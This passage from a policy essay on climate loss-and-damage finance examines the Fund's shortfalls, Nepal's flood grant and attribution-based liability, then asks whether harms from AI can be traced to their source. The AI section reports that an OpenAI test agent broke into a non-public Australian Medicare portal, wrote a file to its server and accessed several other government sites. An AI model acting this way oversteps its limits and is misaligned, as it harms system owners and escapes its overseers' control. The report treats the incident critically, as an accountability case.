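The average request is for $15.9 million, so $342 million would pay for about 21 of the 176 requests. The half reserved for small islands and the least developed countries, $171 million, would pay for ten or eleven, while the least developed countries alone have filed 62.

*Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026), also written for the Third World Network, explains much of the gap between the first two rows. In July, nearly three years after Dubai, donors had not signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges. They had signed for another $128 million but not yet paid it, and the trustee expected that money in instalments until 2028. In total, about 40 per cent of the pledged money had not arrived.

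The money that counts as received includes $27 million in promissory notes, which are donors' written promises to pay on request. The Bank's representative called these "good as cash", but Sherman was less sure and mentioned trouble with such notes "in other places". Palmuu takes this as a reference to the United Kingdom, which uses promissory notes and earlier in 2026 had halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, a larger UN fund for emission cuts and adaptation. If a government can halve its pledge to an established fund, a pledge to a new one is not very secure.

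After the July allocations, including fees, about $96.5 million remained for new decisions. Palmuu's article gives the remainder as "less than a million", which looks like a slip because its own figures don't support it. In a paper, the co-chairs warned that the Fund might run out of capital by the end of 2027.

In July, the board approved an increase from $250 million to $342 million so that it could consider the starter package. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) describes the $92 million difference as the total that the board pledged to award in December. The board has not awarded that money to anyone, and the December total could be quite different. Sheikh expected the board to approve around a dozen requests, which would cost about $190 million at the average size.

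Estimates of what developing countries need each year are far larger. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* describes a letter in which 200 organisations put the need at $400 billion a year. African governments and civil society groups put it at $400 billion to $800 billion, according to News Ghana's *Africa Demands Overhaul of Global Climate Loss and Damage Fund* (2026). Donors' total pledges since 2023 equal about 0.2 per cent of one year's need at the lower estimate.

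The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Fund because the estimates come from groups campaigning for more money and cover total need, some of which governments, insurers and other lenders will meet. The 12 per cent figure is a better measure because it compares the Fund's money with requests governments made under a cap of $20 million each.

### Nepal, August 2026

In August 2026 rock and ice broke away from a glacier on Langtang Lirung, a mountain near Nepal's border with China. The resulting floods ran down the Bhote Koshi and Trishuli rivers, destroyed several hydropower dams and swept away villages. At least 1,451 people died and 5,745 were missing, according to a regional mountain research centre's figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million for Nepal floods* (2026).

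Nepal wrote to the Fund's co-chairs on 31 August. The call for requests had closed in June, so the letter asked for a special decision "to respond rapidly, directly and effectively" and for $20 million over four years. The board had no procedure for such a request. Governments had listed "rapid disbursement modalities" in the governing instrument as something the board might develop, but the board had left them for the Fund's long-term rules.

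Seven weeks later, on 22 October, the board held its first extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million for Nepal, plus $1.6 million in fees. It had never before set money aside for a particular country. Nepal still had to present a full proposal before the money could be released. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) reported that there was no firm timeline for approving the proposal, although other reports said the board was expected to consider it in December.

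The government put the cost of reconstruction at $4.78 billion, so the $20 million would cover 0.4 per cent of it, or $5 million a year over four years. Other donors offered more and moved faster. The UN and its partners appealed for $49.6 million in emergency aid. The United States, which had left the Fund's board the year before, announced $31 million in flood recovery support in September, so it apparently still gives disaster aid when it can choose the recipient.

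Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Wagle, told AFP that the commitment was "very welcome" and called his country a test case for how serious the world was about helping fragile countries, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal*. Fill the Fund, a coalition that presses rich countries to contribute more, also welcomed the step, but in *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) it called the sum "a fraction of the need" and asked for a permanent rapid-response system.

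Board members then argued over whether they had set a precedent. The European Union's Jan Dusík said they had not, though the case offered lessons for the Fund's long-term design. Sheikh replied, "Please do not define the boundaries for learning." Donors had a practical reason to be careful, because if one letter after a disaster could bring $20 million, the $96.5 million left in July would cover only four disasters, and developing countries suffer many more than that in a year.

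Fairness is also a problem, though the campaigners mention it less often. In July the board stressed the "fair and equal treatment" of all requests. Three months later it reserved money for Nepal, which had written outside the call, while 119 governments that had followed the procedure were still waiting. Nepal's need was obviously urgent, but officials in Haiti and Jamaica, which had finished their paperwork, could reasonably ask why they had to wait for the whole queue. A separate emergency fund would avoid the conflict, but the board would first have to find money for it.

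### Where more money could come from

The governing instrument provides for a replenishment every four years, in which donors make new pledges together. The board has decided that the first will start in 2027. At COP30, governments noted "with concern" that the long-term fundraising strategy was late. In July 2026 the board agreed on only a first stage of it, which covers turning pledges into signed agreements, urging new contributions and explaining what the Fund is for. The developed members refused a high-level pledging event in 2026. They also opposed asking for options to speed up the replenishment, but lost that argument.

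Governments' pledges to the Fund have grown slowly, from $661 million at the end of COP28 to $731 million a year later and $817 million by November 2025, and have hardly changed since. The 200 organisations asked for at least $50 billion a year from 2027, $100 billion a year by 2031 and $400 billion a year by 2035. Meeting the 2027 request would require a different way of raising money, since donors would have to give about 60 times as much in one year as they have pledged in three.

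One way to set contributions is as a fixed share of national income, which was also half of Vanuatu's formula in 1991. If the rich countries' combined income is $60 trillion a year, a contribution of $50 billion would cost them about 8 cents in every $100. A contribution of $400 billion would cost 67 cents, close to the 0.7 per cent of national income that the UN has long asked rich countries to give in aid, which few of them do. Finance ministers and Lowland would both know the amount in advance. But each parliament would have to vote for it, and the Fund cannot collect from one that refuses.

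The other way is a levy like the one the European Union suggested in 2022, which would charge an activity rather than a government. If the world emits 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, a charge of $5 a tonne would raise $185 billion a year, more than 200 times all the pledges to date. It would also give a small incentive to burn less fossil fuel. Its income would fall as emissions fell, although the damage from past emissions would continue. Without refunds, poor countries would pay part of the levy through higher prices for fuel, freight and flights. Island states that import most of their food and depend on tourism would be affected most.

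If a government loses interest, its pledge can lapse without anyone deciding to end it, but the government would have to repeal a law in public to end a levy or a fixed contribution. That would make income from either method steadier, and it's also the main reason to expect treasuries to resist.

The Fund's rules would allow it to accept the proceeds of a levy. The governing instrument permits money from "public, private and innovative sources", and "innovative" is the usual diplomatic word for levies. Palmuu reports that an early draft of the July decision contained a similar phrase, but the final text did not. Some campaigners are also wary of a levy. At the July meeting, a speaker for the environmental groups said that loss and damage finance must not be reduced to innovative finance or voluntary contributions, because she regards public grants from rich governments as a legal obligation.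 She presumably worries that a levy would give those governments an excuse not to pay. But none of them has offered anything near the sums she wants, so a levy that raised a tenth of $185 billion would still be a large improvement.

### Slow and empty, or only new?

Critics say the Fund is slow and has almost no money. ActionAid USA wrote in July 2026 that the Fund had not disbursed "a single cent", and blamed much of the delay on the World Bank's arrangements. The governing instrument calls for "a streamlined and rapid approval process", and the Fund's executive director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, has said, "You cannot be too technical when people are actually dying."

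In an interview with AFP before COP31 in Turkey, co-chair Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez of the Dominican Republic said that the Fund was not an emergency response fund and was still working out how its work should connect with emergency aid and long-term recovery. Her co-chair, Georg Børsting of Norway, did not yet see the Nepal decision as a precedent for fast payments. In his view, it established only that the board could hold such a meeting.

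Their defence of the fund's speed is fairly good. The executive director took up his post in November 2024, and the first call opened 13 months later. The Bank's rules explain some of the delay, but the board itself chose to postpone the first four grants because it wanted to see more of the requests first. If it had spent nearly a third of its money on the first four requests to be ready, other applicants would have complained, with good reason. The fund's lack of any disaster procedure when it opened is harder to excuse, since Hurricane Melissa had struck Jamaica five weeks before the first call.

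Rodriguez Tavarez agreed that the needs are "absolutely in the billions", and Børsting said that no single fund could ever meet all the demand. Both are right, but the critics are making a narrower complaint, that the Fund can pay for only about one request in eight. The co-chairs can do little about this because the money has to come from governments, and the developed members turned down a pledging event for 2026. Dhingra predicted that a fund without binding contributions would be short of money, and so far it has been.

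Børsting said there was "no clear answer" yet to where the Fund could make a difference. With grants of this size, it might do most for harm that other institutions neglect. A development bank could lend much more for Lowland's roads, but $20 million could buy land for the people of the vanished island, move them there together and pay for a new temple. Lowland's government would still have to find the other $280 million. The board has asked the secretariat to show what is "unique and distinct" about the Fund's work, and projects like this relocation would fit that description.

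## Can climate damage be traced to particular states and billed to them?

To bill particular emitters for a disaster, a country has to show that warming caused the disaster and whose emissions caused the warming, neither of which the Fund requires. Scientists now have methods for showing both, and in 2025 judges in Germany and The Hague agreed that the law could in principle use the results. The calculation is simple, but a defendant can dispute every number in it.

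### How much of the flood was due to warming?

Suppose a flood does $4 billion of damage in a country somewhat larger than Lowland. Event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much more likely or more severe warming made such an event. Researchers estimate p₁, the chance in any one year of a flood at least this bad in today's climate, and p₀, the chance in a climate without human emissions. They use weather records, and climate models that they run with and without the extra greenhouse gases. The share of the risk that comes from warming is the fraction of attributable risk:

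1 − (p₀ ÷ p₁)

The physicist Myles Allen proposed the scientific basis for climate liability claims in 2003. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) illustrates his reasoning with a flood whose risk has tripled. Warming accounts for two-thirds of that risk, so by Allen's reasoning the emitters should carry two-thirds of the harm. If warming instead raised the chance of a flood from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, the fraction of the risk due to warming would be 1 − ¼, or 0.75, and $3 billion of a $4 billion loss would be attributable to climate change.

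The fraction is a probability. In a century of today's climate the country can expect four such floods instead of one, so three of the four are due to warming, but nobody can say which three. Charging for 75 per cent of the damage from every flood would be correct on average, which a fund may accept more readily than a judge deciding a case about a single flood.

Poor countries tend to have the weakest evidence for either probability, because estimating a 1 per cent chance takes many decades of rainfall measurements. In 2023 World Weather Attribution, a network of scientists who analyse disasters soon after they happen, studied floods that had killed hundreds of people in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It could not determine what part climate change had played because there were too few usable records. If researchers can only estimate that the old chance of the $4 billion flood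 was between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the fraction lies between 0.5 and 0.875, and the attributable loss between $2 billion and $3.5 billion. The claimant normally has to prove its case, so gaps in its records count against it.

Warming also makes floods deeper, which the fraction does not capture well. Suppose the same storm in a cooler climate would have left the river 20 centimetres lower. If the river would still have topped the embankment, the damage might have been $3.5 billion, so warming added $0.5 billion. If the embankment would have held, warming caused the whole $4 billion in damage. Callahan and Mankin therefore think the fraction may not be suitable for measuring harm to people, which often depends on how intense an event was and can rise sharply once a threshold is crossed.

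The defendant will also ask why the embankment was so low. Under the rules of state responsibility, a court setting reparation must consider whether the injured state wilfully or negligently contributed to the damage. The injured state has a fair answer if it could not borrow the money to raise the embankment, but if one of its ministries let the repair money disappear, the court might cut the compensation by half or more.

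### Dividing the $3 billion among emitters

Source attribution divides responsibility for the harm among the countries or companies whose emissions contributed to it. In the simplest version, each pays in proportion to its cumulative emissions. Suppose Northland has produced 20 per cent of the world's cumulative emissions, roughly the real share of the United States. It would then owe $0.6 billion of the $3 billion.

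Damage can be divided this way only because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a tonne emitted anywhere has the same effect. Northland can still contest its 20 per cent share.

One way to dispute the bill is to argue about the date from which emissions are counted. Callahan and Mankin estimated the losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 that are attributable to an emitter with 5 per cent of global emissions. The figure is $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, the date of the first successful projection of warming reported from inside ExxonMobil, and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching a consensus on warming. The date matters even more for a real country, because its share of global emissions also changes. An early date raises the share of Britain and Germany, while a late one moves much of the bill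 to China. Northland would say that it should not pay for emissions that nobody knew to be dangerous, and the flooded country would answer that Northland still has the wealth those emissions produced.

The other argument is about trade. National inventories count emissions in the country where the fuel is burned. If a factory in China burns Australian coal to make steel for Northland's cars, the emissions count as China's, although one could make a case for billing Australia or Northland. A formula that governments agree in advance, like the one Vanuatu proposed in 1991, has to choose one of the three. Courts hearing separate claims could choose differently and bill the same tonne more than once.

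The table shows how changing one assumption affects Northland's bill. For the fifth row, Northland's share of emissions since 1990 is assumed to be 12 per cent.

| Assumption | Loss counted | Fraction due to warming | Northland's share | Northland's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $4 billion | 0.75 | 20% | $600 million |
| The old chance was 0.5%, not 1% | $4 billion | 0.875 | 20% | $700 million |
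| The old chance was 2% | $4 billion | 0.5 | 20% | $400 million |
| The court blames half the loss on a neglected embankment | $2 billion | 0.75 | 20% | $300 million |
| Emissions count only from 1990 | $4 billion | 0.75 | 12% | $360 million |
| Northland wins all of the last three points | $2 billion | 0.5 | 12% | $120 million |

Courts also do not usually bill by share. Many ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If each equal step of warming multiplies the chance of the flood by the same factor, the chance without Northland's fifth of the warming would have been about 3 per cent instead of 4. Northland therefore accounts for 24 per cent of the risk, or $970 million of the $4 billion in flood damage. Five emitters of the same size, each judged separately this way, would together owe more than $4.8 billion.

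If the court instead requires proof that a defendant's emissions were more likely than not the cause, none of the five is liable. Each accounts for 24 per cent of the risk, less than half, although together they account for 75 per cent. Judges have faced a similar problem in cases over products such as asbestos and drugs, where a victim cannot show whose product did the harm, and some have made each manufacturer pay according to its market share. Callahan and Mankin warn that other courts have restricted this approach.

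### The trillion-dollar estimates

Callahan and Mankin tried to meet the "but for" test by estimating how much richer the world would be if one company's emissions had never occurred. They covered 111 large fossil fuel producers, counting the companies' own emissions and those from customers burning their fuel. They then calculated the damage from extreme heat in three steps.

The researchers first used a simplified climate model to simulate the global temperature about a thousand times with all emissions included, then again without the emissions of the company in question. Chevron's emissions, for example, account for about 0.025°C of the warming by 2020, out of a little over 1°C. Next they used patterns from 80 runs of larger models to translate the global difference into local changes in the temperature of the five hottest days of each year. Finally they estimated the income lost to hotter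 days from a statistical relationship between past heat and economic growth. Each extra degree on those five days reduces growth by more than one percentage point in a tropical region, and by much less in a temperate one. They assumed that economies recover within two or three years.

| Producer | Heat losses worldwide, 1991–2020 | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
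| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

State-owned companies account for about half of the $28 trillion. The same method works for countries. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 is associated with another $834 billion in heat losses, so Northland's 20 per cent would correspond to nearly $17 trillion over thirty years, or more than $550 billion a year, from heat alone. In 2022 the same two researchers published estimates for real countries based on average temperatures. They found that the five largest emitters (the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India) had caused about $6 trillion in income losses since 1990.

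The steps from emissions to local heat rest on well-tested physics. The step from heat to income is weaker, because it applies an average relationship, estimated across many regions and years, to places that may not have followed it. This matters most for single events, which are what claimants usually sue over. Chevron's estimated share of the damage from Russia's 2010 heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a loss of $7.7 billion to a gain of $1 billion, which a company could use in its defence. The totals over thirty years are much more certain, since even the 99 per cent ranges for the five largest companies exclude zero.

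Callahan and Mankin did not subtract the benefits of the energy, which they say customers have already paid these companies well for. They chose to study heat because its link to warming is well established and its costs are large, so their totals leave out floods, storms and sea level rise. The totals therefore include very little of the damage a small island state would claim for.

In September 2025 Yann Quilcaille of ETH Zurich and colleagues extended the physical part of this research with a study in *Nature* of 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. They attributed about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century to those producers. They did not estimate the cost of the damage, and the international disaster database they used contains few African heatwaves, so the gap in poor countries' records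 affects this study too.

Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to hearing these claims, which seems right for large emitters and large totals. They accept that claims may still fail on legal grounds, for example because judges think climate policy belongs to parliaments. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded and that none of those had won liability damages. Some legislators have tried to avoid the difficulties of going to court by writing the charges into law. Vermont was the first US state to pass such a law.

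### A farmer's claim against a power company

The best-known attempt to make one emitter pay its share is a lawsuit that Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, filed in 2015 against the German electricity company RWE, which has no power stations in Peru. His house in Huaraz lies below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice above it melts. He asked RWE to pay 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting the town from the lake, or about €17,000, because researchers had attributed that share of historical industrial emissions to the company. He did not ask for compensation, since the lake had not flooded his house.

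A regional court in Essen dismissed a Peruvian homeowner's claim against the energy company RWE in 2016. On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm decided that the claim should proceed to a hearing of the evidence, and in 2022 judges and experts travelled to Huaraz, in Peru. The claim relied on a section of the German civil code that lets an owner require a neighbour to stop interfering with his property. RWE argued that a house in Peru was not neighbouring property and that its power stations had government permits.

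On 28 May 2025 the court rejected these objections but dismissed the claim. It held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for climate risks to property abroad, that distance is no defence, and that a German permit does not oblige a Peruvian owner to put up with the danger. An emitter that refuses to help prevent the damage could have to pay a share of the costs in proportion to its emissions. But the court's expert put the chance of floodwater reaching Lliuya's house within the next thirty years at about 1 per cent, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. The court considered this danger too small for the claim to succeed and did not allow a further appeal.

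The claim failed over the facts of one house, so the judges never had to decide how much of the danger was due to warming. The ruling applies only to private companies and does not bind other German courts, but it is probably the clearest endorsement so far of billing an emitter for a small fraction of a shared harm. Ten years of litigation and a court visit to the Andes cost far more than the €17,000 claimed, and a claimant without a sponsor would never have started.

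### What the world court said about states

A campaign led by Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly in March 2023 to ask the International Court of Justice what obligations states have on climate change. Before answering, the judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with the chair of the IPCC and eight other scientists, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* describes. The court's unanimous answer, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding and does not find any particular state responsible.

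The Court found that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whether or not it is a party to the climate treaties. So the duty also applies to the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement. States must exercise due diligence, and the Court said that conduct such as licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels could be wrongful. It did not address liability for harm from lawful conduct, which was outside the question.

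The Court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties' own arrangements for loss and damage replace the ordinary law of state responsibility. It read Article 8 of the Paris Agreement as concerning cooperation, found nothing in it that excluded the ordinary rules, and took the no-liability sentence of 2015 as confirming this reading.

Other participants argued that there were too many emitters to hold any one of them responsible. The Court answered that an injured state may bring a claim against any responsible state without suing the rest. It cited its 2022 judgment on Uganda's conduct in the Congo war, in which it said that judges should sometimes allocate responsibility for part of an injury among the actors who caused it.

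The Court was more cautious about causation than campaigners sometimes suggest. A state can breach its duty without causing damage, so Lowland could win a ruling that Northland must cut its emissions without proving any harm. States that have suffered no injury can ask for such a ruling too. Lowland would have to prove causation if it asked for money. Some participants told the Court that causation was impossible to prove for climate harm, and others that judges should presume it. The Court rejected both positions and kept its existing test of "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". It called the test flexible enough for climate change, but conceded that the causal link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution.

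The Court's two elements of causation correspond to the two steps of the worked sum. But the sum includes every tonne Northland emitted, and Northland would owe reparation only for the harm caused by its lack of diligence, because the wrong is that lack of diligence and not the emissions themselves.

If the same fraction of 0.75 applies to Lowland's $300 million flood, the attributable loss is $225 million, and Northland's 20 per cent share is $45 million. But if a diligent Northland would have emitted a quarter less, only the excess is wrongful. That excess is 5 per cent of the world's total emissions, so the bill falls to about $11 million, less than the Fund's $20 million ceiling for a single grant. Lowland could sue other emitters, but it would have to prove the excess of each, and somebody would have to decide what diligence required of a government in 1995.

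The Court left the questions of when the duties began and when a breach occurred to be decided in particular cases. The judges may not have agreed on a date. In a separate opinion, Judge Yusuf called the Court's approach excessively formalistic and argued that climate justice requires reckoning with historical responsibility. He has a point, since the choice of date can change the bill by more than half.

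Past awards suggest that Lowland should not expect a large sum. In 2022 the Court awarded the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million of the more than $11 billion it had claimed. In 2018 the Court awarded Costa Rica about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had claimed from Nicaragua for damage to a wetland. Both cases involved a single defendant and a dispute that had been before the Court for years.

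Lowland would also need a court with the power to hear the case. The United States, China and Russia do not generally accept the World Court's jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may offer another route, because it requires binding settlement of many disputes between its members, and the World Court accepted that greenhouse gas emissions can count as marine pollution under it. China and Russia are members, but the United States is not. A claim about a river flood would fit the convention badly, while one about dying reefs or a coast lost to rising seas might fit well.

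### The vote of May 2026

Vanuatu then took the opinion back to the General Assembly. On 20 May 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", according to IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*. The Irish Examiner's *UN backs historic climate crisis ruling, despite US attempts to stop resolution* reports a vote of 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions.

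SDG News' *Climate Governance Is Expanding* (2026) lists the eight as the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Yemen and Liberia. Four of the top five companies in Callahan and Mankin's table have their headquarters in the first three. Saudi Arabia appealed to historical responsibility at the Fund's board two months later, which suggests that its government is more willing to accept the principle when it applies only to other countries.

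According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), the resolution repeats the Court's finding that a breach can lead to a duty of reparation and asks for a UN report in 2027. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office that the vote confirmed that "no State is above its obligations". The Alliance of Small Island States also welcomed the vote.

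The resolution is a non-binding political endorsement of the opinion. The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026) reported that the resolution's sponsors had toned it down under pressure from large emitters. Still, a vote of 141 countries will make it harder for a government to dismiss the opinion as the view of a few judges. The resolution sets no figure, start date or procedure for claims.

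### Is paying into the Fund now a legal duty?

Many campaigners think the Court has settled whether states must finance the Fund. The Loss and Damage Collaboration's *The obligations of states in respect of climate change* (2025), a brief for climate negotiators, lists cooperation in addressing loss and damage among states' binding obligations. *What the ICJ Opinion Means for Loss and Damage Finance* (Martínez Blanco, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, concluding that loss and damage finance "is not discretionary".

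The Court held that states must cooperate in good faith to protect the climate, and that financial assistance is one of the principal forms of cooperation. Martínez Blanco and colleagues infer that a rich state may be failing to cooperate if it predictably gives the Fund too little or delays its replenishment, and that voluntary pledges cannot be the only basis of the Fund's finances. They add the duties to prevent and repair harm, and describe the Fund as the way states carry out all three duties.

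The main difficulty is that the Court, in paragraph 415, noted that the Fund's rules limit it to "complementary and additional support" and took this as confirming that governments did not intend to base contributions on state responsibility. Martínez Blanco and colleagues quote the passage and answer that it does not release anyone from the ordinary law. They are right, but their larger claim is still unsupported, because the law of responsibility cannot require a payment that falls outside it.

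This objection does not defeat the duty to cooperate, which applies even if no state has broken the law. But the Court left states free to choose how to cooperate, so long as they act in good faith and with due diligence. A government that gives to disaster relief, to insurance pools or directly to Lowland can say that it has cooperated without paying into the Fund. The Court did treat finance under the Paris Agreement as an obligation, and one that can be judged adequate or not by what rich countries can afford and what poor ones need. But the Agreement does not commit countries to pay for loss and damage.

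The more defensible reading is that rich states have some legal duty to help, but no duty to use this Fund or pay any particular amount. A government that gave nothing through any channel would be in real legal difficulty, but one that pledged $50 million and paid it late probably would not be, even though that is a small sum.

Martínez Blanco and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the Fund cannot replace reparation. They cite a 2025 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights observed that the Fund does not seek to ensure full reparation for the damage. Paragraph 415 supports this conclusion. If contributions have nothing to do with responsibility, Northland cannot pay into the Fund and then tell a court that it has settled its debt to Lowland. The governments that insisted on keeping liability out of the Fund may therefore have given up that defence.

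## What harm can AI do to a country, and can it be traced?

To seek compensation, a country harmed by AI built elsewhere has to trace the damage first to the technology and then to particular actors, much as a flooded country has to trace its losses to climate change and then to particular emitters. The difficulty depends on the kind of harm. If an AI system breaks into a government computer, a single company may have a record of everything the system did. But if foreign clients gradually replace a country's call centres with AI, nobody has such a record, and even the size of the loss can only be estimated.

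### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government website and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. This chronology comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

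In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and written a small test file to the server. The agent also accessed Medicare statistics that were not public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

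The rest of the inventory is less certain. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, but OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no sign of this. Although Edison's article is a weak source, the disagreement shows how much the early description of the harm depended on the company that caused it. Edison also reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, opened a forensic investigation.

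The government learned of the breach late. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that the company began after its agents hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face. OpenAI waited until 10 September, 29 days later, to email a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia's staff found the email the following afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

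OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He opened with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company should have told the affected parties much sooner, but had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Most usefully for other countries, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

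Redress has been limited. OpenAI apologised, gave the government technical help and promised money for better cyber defences, according to Punto Informatico's *Obblighi e sanzioni per le aziende AI in Australia*. It also announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). The promised money is closer to a solidarity payment than to damages, because OpenAI offered it voluntarily and it is meant to fund future defences, not to cover the cost of this breach.

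HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is also unclear whether a crime occurred. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, calls the question unresolved, while HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

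In any case, a claim would have covered little beyond the hours that Australian staff spent investigating and repairing the portal. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and Arab48 reports that the information the agent took later became public.

The government has focused on future breaches. It plans a regulator with the power to fine AI companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. It is also considering a criminal offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Albanese expects to bring the AI legislation to parliament in 2027. Until then, companies can choose whether to report, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both told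 parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report.

### What a log can prove

By the standards of climate litigation, the Medicare evidence is very good. OpenAI could identify the agent, the task, the portal and the files. One company had built the model, run it and given it the task, so no one had to estimate a fraction of attributable risk or divide the harm among emitters.

But the company held that evidence. Australia has a round-the-clock cyber security centre, and it still found out from an email. Lowland, the imaginary poor river country, would have been even less likely to notice an intruder in its hospital network. If it had noticed some unusual traffic, it would have had no way to connect it to a particular model.

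Searching the logs is also expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. At that rate, 40 days of searching costs as much as the climate fund set aside for Nepal after the August floods. The review will miss anything that happened before November 2025. To its credit, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but a country without a reporting law depends on that goodwill, and the company deciding whether to notify it would also be the one that has to pay.

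Incidents become harder to trace when more parties are involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but did not go through with it. Although the case involved one victim, one company and a text anyone could read, it would still have raised the question of which country's courts and law applied.

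In the second case, a firm in a Southeast Asian country builds a medical advice chatbot on an American model that anyone can download, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The country's courts can probably hold the local firm responsible, but a small firm may be unable to pay for the injuries even if the patients win. The law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes anything, and the developer never saw the conversations.

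Criminals using AI are even harder to trace. If a gang runs a downloaded model on its own computers to shut down Lowland's hospital, the developer has no logs of the attack. Investigators would have to find the gang through ordinary police work, and they might never learn which model it used.

Tran adapts a scheme that sorts risks by complexity and how long a response takes. Private insurers cope best with simple harms that have identifiable victims and can be dealt with quickly, and struggle with complex harms that build up slowly across society. The Medicare breach is close to the simple kind, while the loss of a country's export trade is close to the complex kind.

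### Countries that sell office work

The Philippines and India both earn a large part of their foreign income by doing office work for companies abroad. The Philippine industry association, IBPAP, counted about $38 billion in revenue and 1.8 million workers in 2024, many of them in call centres, and expected revenue of about $40 billion in 2025. India's industry is several times larger and does more software work. Its association, Nasscom, put the whole technology sector's revenue at about $283 billion for the year to March 2025, most of it from exports.

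These totals were still growing nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, so any loss has to be measured against what the industry would otherwise have earned. By Nasscom's figures, the Indian industry's growth slowed from about 15 per cent in the year to March 2022 to about 5 per cent three years later. Generative AI arrived during that period, but the earlier year was the height of the pandemic boom in software spending, and a steep rise in American interest rates then made clients more careful with their budgets.

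Job cuts are no easier to interpret. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software exporter, announced that it would cut about 2 per cent of its staff, or some 12,000 people. Many commentators blamed AI, but the chief executive denied this and attributed the cuts to a mismatch of skills. He had a commercial reason to say so, since a company that sells labour doesn't want clients to conclude that software can replace it. Other companies have the opposite incentive and may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so an employer's explanation is weak evidence of whether AI caused the cuts.

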